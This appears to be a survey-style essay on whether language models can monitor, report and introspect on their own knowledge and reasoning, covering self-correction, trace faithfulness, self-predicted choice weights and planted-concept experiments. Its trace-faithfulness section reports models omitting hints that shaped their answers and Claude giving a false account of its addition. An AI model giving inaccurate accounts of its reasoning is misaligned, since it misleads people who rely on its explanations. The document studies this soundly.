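An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, has a further option when it is unsure: it can look the answer up. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that better metacognition would help agents weigh the costs of actions such as retrieving information. In a simple case, let p be the probability that the agent's own answer is right and s the probability that it will be right after a search. If the search costs c, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer, searching pays when

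s − c > p

With s = 0.95 and c = 0.05, the agent should search whenever its confidence is below 90%. If searching has almost no downside and nearly always works, it should search almost every time. An agent that always searches may therefore be behaving sensibly without using any estimate of its own knowledge.

Researchers have faced the same problem with apes. Subias and colleagues describe a test in which an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape can bend down and look into the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. When looking took more effort, apes looked much less often if they knew where the food was, but kept looking if they didn't. A habit of searching until food appears wouldn't produce this difference.

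The same test would work for agents. If each search became slower or more expensive, an agent that monitored its knowledge should first give up searches for things it already knew. An agent that had only learned to look up recent events would keep searching for a recent fact even if the fact was in its training data. Such a rule can be useful, but like asking for help with purple, it depends on the type of question and not on what the agent knows. Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of agent by comparing an agent's searches on questions that are equally recent and obscure, only some of which it can answer without searching.

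## Whether models can assess and report their own reasoning

It is harder for an agent to check its own reasoning than to look something up, because when checking, it must rely on the same abilities that may have produced any mistake instead of on outside help.

A student who rereads her proof may notice a wrong step. She may also be able to explain truthfully how she found the proof, and she may know things about her own thinking, such as which idea came to her first, that a classmate with all her notes couldn't work out. These abilities don't always occur together. A teacher may find the error without knowing how the student made it, and the student may remember exactly how she reasoned and still believe the wrong step. A language model could likewise have any one of these abilities without the others.

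### Finding one's own errors

In some early experiments that seemed to show models correcting themselves, the researchers had told the model which answers were wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed this out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school word problems without this help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. Its accuracy rose when it revised only the answers that were wrong.

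Some simple arithmetic shows why a review can do harm. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, and f the share of those that the model wrongly abandons. Let d be the share of wrong answers that it reconsiders, and r the chance that a replacement is right. If abandoned right answers always become wrong ones, a review helps only when

(1 − a) × d × r > a × f

Suppose a is 0.955, and the model reconsiders half of its errors and fixes half of those. The left side is then about 0.011. Because the model has far more right answers than errors, abandoning just 1.2% of the right answers would cancel the gain.

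Feedback that identifies the wrong answers reduces f to zero, so revising can't lower accuracy. It can help even a model that can't tell what went wrong. On a question with four options, once three have been marked wrong, the model only has to choose the one that is left. Code tests and Lean's proof checks likewise catch errors that the model would otherwise have to find itself.

Some models may still benefit from reviewing their answers, despite GPT-4's result. In the experiments on its stored confidence, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. If 60% of its answers were right at first, replacing the rejected answers would raise its accuracy as long as more than about 9% of the replacements were right. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting models to reflect improved their performance on reasoning tasks.

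They also describe experiments in which models debated each other over several rounds. The models started out overconfident and became more certain as the debate went on. Both sides could be highly confident of winning, although only one could win. Kornblith's warning about reflection seems to apply to models too.

### Backtracking and long traces

Training experiments suggest that the second thoughts in reasoning traces are often useful, and not just a habit of style. Small models learned from traces that expressed little uncertainty, because the model that wrote them had been given extra information about the problems. The small models improved quickly on familiar problems, but their performance on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%. The traces may have differed in other ways too, so the lack of expressed uncertainty may not explain the whole drop.

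Backtracking can also go wrong. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirroring the Mind* that reasoning models often derive valid intermediate steps but then fail to reach the correct answer, either because they keep exploring or because they don't recognise that they already have enough to answer. They attribute many of these failures to poor control of the reasoning process rather than a lack of reasoning ability.

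Models that reason better don't necessarily assess their own reasoning better. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not reliably better at telling their correct inferences from their incorrect ones, and in some series the smallest models did this best. The researchers attributed the problem to long, deterministic reasoning traces, which raised accuracy but made self-evaluation worse. Training small models on large models' traces also made the small models' self-evaluation worse, which is good evidence that the traces are part of the cause.

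This seems to conflict with the finding that models that write a trace state confidence closer to the true probability, but calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. The kind of trace may also matter. When researchers made DeepSeek reason at length before answering simple factual questions, its stated confidence became much more useful, apparently because the trace brought up alternative answers. A trace that considers both Sydney and Canberra contains evidence of how close the decision was, while one that goes straight to Sydney makes the answer look certain.

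In the DeepSeek experiments, a separate model that read only the trace produced confidence figures very similar to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may therefore have derived its confidence from the text of its trace, as any reader could. That would still be a way of monitoring its work, but it wouldn't require privileged access to anything inside the network.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

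A model can reach a right answer after writing wrong steps, so its reasoning trace may not be a record of how it reached the answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested this with models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On three sets of questions, the rates at which a correct answer followed an incorrect trace were 26%, 33% and 72%. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that training on another model's medical reasoning improved a model's answers but made its written reasoning worse. The reasoning contained more errors even when the answer was right both before and after training.

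Two errors can cancel out, but they are unlikely to do so this often. Some of the computation that produced these answers probably happened in activations that the trace didn't describe.

Researchers can test this more directly by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is there, the hint influenced it, and a truthful account should mention it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models acknowledged the hints they used in only a minority of their traces. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. An unstated pattern in the prompt can also influence the answer. When the correct answer to every example in a prompt was the first option, models tended to choose the first option in the next question too.

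A trace that leaves out a hint is weak evidence that the model had no information about the hint's influence. The model might have had that information and left it out, since training on final answers doesn't reward it for mentioning where an answer came from. Similarly, a model that expresses no doubt might have no information about its uncertainty, or might have it and not report it.

Claude's account of how it adds is harder to explain as an omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, but when Anthropic's researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It probably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and to add by having its parameters adjusted until its answers were right. That training would not have required the explanation to match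 the calculation.

### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Models do better at reporting how much different factors influenced a choice. In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had 436 people and several models choose between homes that differed in six respects, then say how much weight they gave each. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's.

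A model could do well on this test without access to its own decision process. It could use general knowledge of what home buyers care about, or infer its weights from earlier choices still in the conversation. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out both explanations. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices according to random weights, which common sense couldn't predict. Then they asked for the weights in a new conversation, where the earlier choices weren't included. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the learned weights, and further training in self-report made the reports more accurate.

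Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for what such reports depend on inside the network. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. In one case, Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine and cares to different degrees about noise, price and three other attributes. The value of a machine to him is

U = Σ p(i) × (x(i) − min(i)) / (max(i) − min(i))

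Here x(i) is the machine's score on attribute i, min(i) and max(i) are the lowest and highest possible scores, and p(i) is the weight Samsa gives to the attribute. Suppose only noise and price matter, with weights of −0.8 and −0.2. The quietest and most expensive machine is then worth −0.2, and the loudest and cheapest −0.8, so he should choose the quiet one. The training data contained only choices like this and never mentioned the weights.

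After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion parameters made choices whose implied weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to make the choices long before it could describe them accurately, and it learned to describe them without being trained to do so.

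The researchers then compared which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported their weights accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In models that didn't, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The overall similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. The overlap in the accurate models suggests that the report and the choice depend partly on the same stored preferences, which makes it less likely that an accurate report is a separately learned description that happens to be true.

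These experiments are narrow, testing preferences that the researchers put into the models, and they may not show a model observing a decision as it happens. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Plunkett and his colleagues grant that their models may be reporting stored knowledge about themselves, much as a person can say she dislikes noise without thinking of any particular purchase.

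*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tested self-reports in a version of Turing's game. Models and people judged whether they were reading a person or a machine, then reported which features of language they had relied on. GPT-4 was worse than people at naming the cues that had actually influenced its judgements. GPT-5 correctly named several of its cues, and when judging AI it did as well as people or slightly better on this measure. But on a second measure of how well the reported cues matched the real ones, GPT-5 scored well below people.

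### How well people know their reasons

Psychologists have long known that people give false accounts of their own reasons. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

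In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked for reasons. People usually missed the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that it also occurs with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements, and links such false explanations to decisions that have only weak support in the person's mind.

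More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights people said they gave the attributes and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which made an accurate report easy, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Paid observers who saw all of someone's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices, so those people must have known something that their choices didn't reveal.

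A false explanation doesn't prove that a model didn't reason. Most people would say that the people who compared the faces were thinking, even though they gave false accounts of their reasons. It is still fair to require a true account when deciding whether to *believe* an explanation. A doctor who asks a model why it suggested a diagnosis needs a true answer, even if a colleague might also have given a false one.

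Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 should also be compared with people's accounts of similar processes. Claude answered without writing any intermediate steps, which is closer to how people recognise a face than to how an adult adds by carrying the 1. People can't explain how they recognise a face either, although they can correctly report carrying the 1. When a model writes out its working, it can at least quote the steps, although they may not be all of its reasoning.

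### Predicting one's own behaviour

Morris and colleagues' comparison with observers also tests for privileged access, and researchers have run similar tests on models. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour in imaginary situations, such as whether it would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of what the first one did. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that the first model had information not available from its behaviour. Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks but could not produce it on more complex ones.

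Steyvers and Peters note that some researchers interpret this result as privileged access of the kind people have to their own thoughts. Singh and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, which Binder and colleagues also recognised. The model may partly run through the imaginary situation and report the result. A person asked whether she would answer "Canberra" or "Sydney" can likewise silently answer the geography question and report her answer. A second model can't do this equally well, because it would run a different computation. So the first model would have privileged access in the report's sense without representing anything about its own mental states.

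Models tested without special training have done worse. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no more closely than they matched a similar model's, which suggests that it wasn't consulting its own knowledge of language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a test in which models guessed their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

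These findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use information about itself, and Song and colleagues showed that models don't automatically use such information whenever it would help. Grammar judgments may also be a poor test of introspection, because a model could judge well from knowledge of which sentences people accept, without using its own probabilities.

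### Detecting planted concepts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing a model's activations, because they then know what a true report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations as it read a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then added the pattern to Claude's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

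The yes-or-no question matters because a model asked what it is thinking about may say a planted word, such as "bread", only because the pattern makes that word more likely. Saying "yes, I detect something" requires a further step. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials when the pattern was planted at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one.

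Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey planted "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The control trials, which had no planted concept, were also easier than ordinary use because the prompt had explained the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the planted concept.

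Another experiment tested whether Claude uses its earlier activations when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the different answers must have depended on activations from before the reply.

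Two groups tested open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest available models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how detection works and how training affects it. Each of Lederman and Mahowald's figures in the table comes from the layer with the best result, and their rates exclude incoherent replies.

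| Model | Researchers | Reported a planted concept | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | at least about 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | Macar and colleagues | 64% | 24% | 7% |

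The last two rows come from the same model. Post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this was hiding some detections. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma reported planted concepts about six times as often, with a modest rise in false alarms. But post-training also seems to create the ability to detect planted concepts. Before post-training, Gemma reported one in about 40% of trials, whether or not one was there.

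Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detected a disturbance but could not identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly recognised the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible story about it.

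They also found signs of a bias towards saying yes. In one setting, Qwen with a planted concept claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported planted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect in that setting. But at many other layers, it said yes as often when the question was about a different model as when it was about itself.

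### What the models detect

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called this an injected thought. When they could also choose "manipulation of the prompt", Llama did little better than chance at telling the two apart, and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation at all.

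This is a strong objection to the claim that the models recognise interference with their activations in particular, but a weaker one to the claim that they monitor themselves at all. A person with a tune in her head may not know whether she heard it on the radio or thought of it herself, but she has still noticed the tune. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor itself without being able to identify the source of what it detects, but they argue that the experiments don't show whether the models monitor themselves.

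Asking *where* a disturbance occurred avoids the bias towards yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, planted a concept at one of ten places in a text and had the model name the place or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. The researchers found a group of attention components that influence whether a model reports anything, and one or two others that help select the place. When they redirected those one or two to a different place, the models most often reported that place. When they planted random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the change.

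However, a high score on such a test may not require much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences in the open model OLMo 3 and trained a simple probe to identify it from the activations. When the model's parameters were still random, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. After the model had a little training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 90% of the time.

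A disturbance therefore leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning. But the model failed to report it at first and had to learn how, which shows that having the information isn't enough. A model that can identify the disturbed sentence may still be unable to explain why it chose one diagnosis over another.

### The dispute over the word "introspection"

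Whether these results count as introspection depends partly on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) defend what they call a lightweight account. Roughly, a system introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states through a causal process that connects the state to the description. This doesn't require consciousness. In one of their two examples, a Google Gemini model described its creative process after writing a poem, and they see no reason to think that the description reflected what had happened inside the model. In the other, a Gemini model used text it had produced to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the judgement.

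One objection is that anybody could read the text and make the same judgement. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore want a stricter definition, under which a system must learn about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey sets four conditions: the description must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must not go through text the model has written, and the model must represent the state internally before describing it. Gemini's temperature judgement fails the third condition. Lindsey grants that the experiments with planted concepts give only indirect evidence for the fourth.

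Singh and colleagues treat the fourth condition as central. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but few people would call the rule introspective. They want evidence of a separate process whose states are *about* other states, and they think researchers will have to look inside models to find it. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words.

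Philosophers disagree about whether introspection needs such a process even in people. Some compare introspection to an inner sense that scans the mind. Others think people often learn what they believe by looking at the world, as when someone asks whether you believe it will rain and you look at the sky instead of examining your beliefs. Gemma fits the second view better, because it judged its own answers with much the same ability it used on other answers.

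The philosopher Daria Zakharova rejects the lightweight account in *Missing the Subject*. Zakharova argues that introspection needs a subject who persists while it takes place, and that a language model has none because each step in a conversation is a separate event that may even run in a different data centre. This objection seems too strong. Later steps draw on activations from earlier ones, as the experiment with the word "bread" showed, and it isn't clear why a brief report would need more continuity than that.

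Zakharova's second objection fits the evidence better. If you have a headache, you may be wrong about its cause but not about who has it. A model that judges its temperature from a text can be wrong about whose temperature it is, because the text could have come from another model. The planted concepts seem to avoid this problem, since nothing in the text reveals them. But at some layers Qwen said yes just as often about another model, so its answers there gave no sign that it distinguished its own states from the other model's.

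Zakharova also argues that the lightweight account includes too much, because many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition of introspection is similar, can answer that their definition requires a system to represent its *mental* states, so a laptop that slows down when its processor gets hot doesn't qualify. But then whether language models can introspect depends on whether they have mental states. Critics who deny that models think would also deny that they have mental states, so they could accept every result about planted concepts without calling it introspection.
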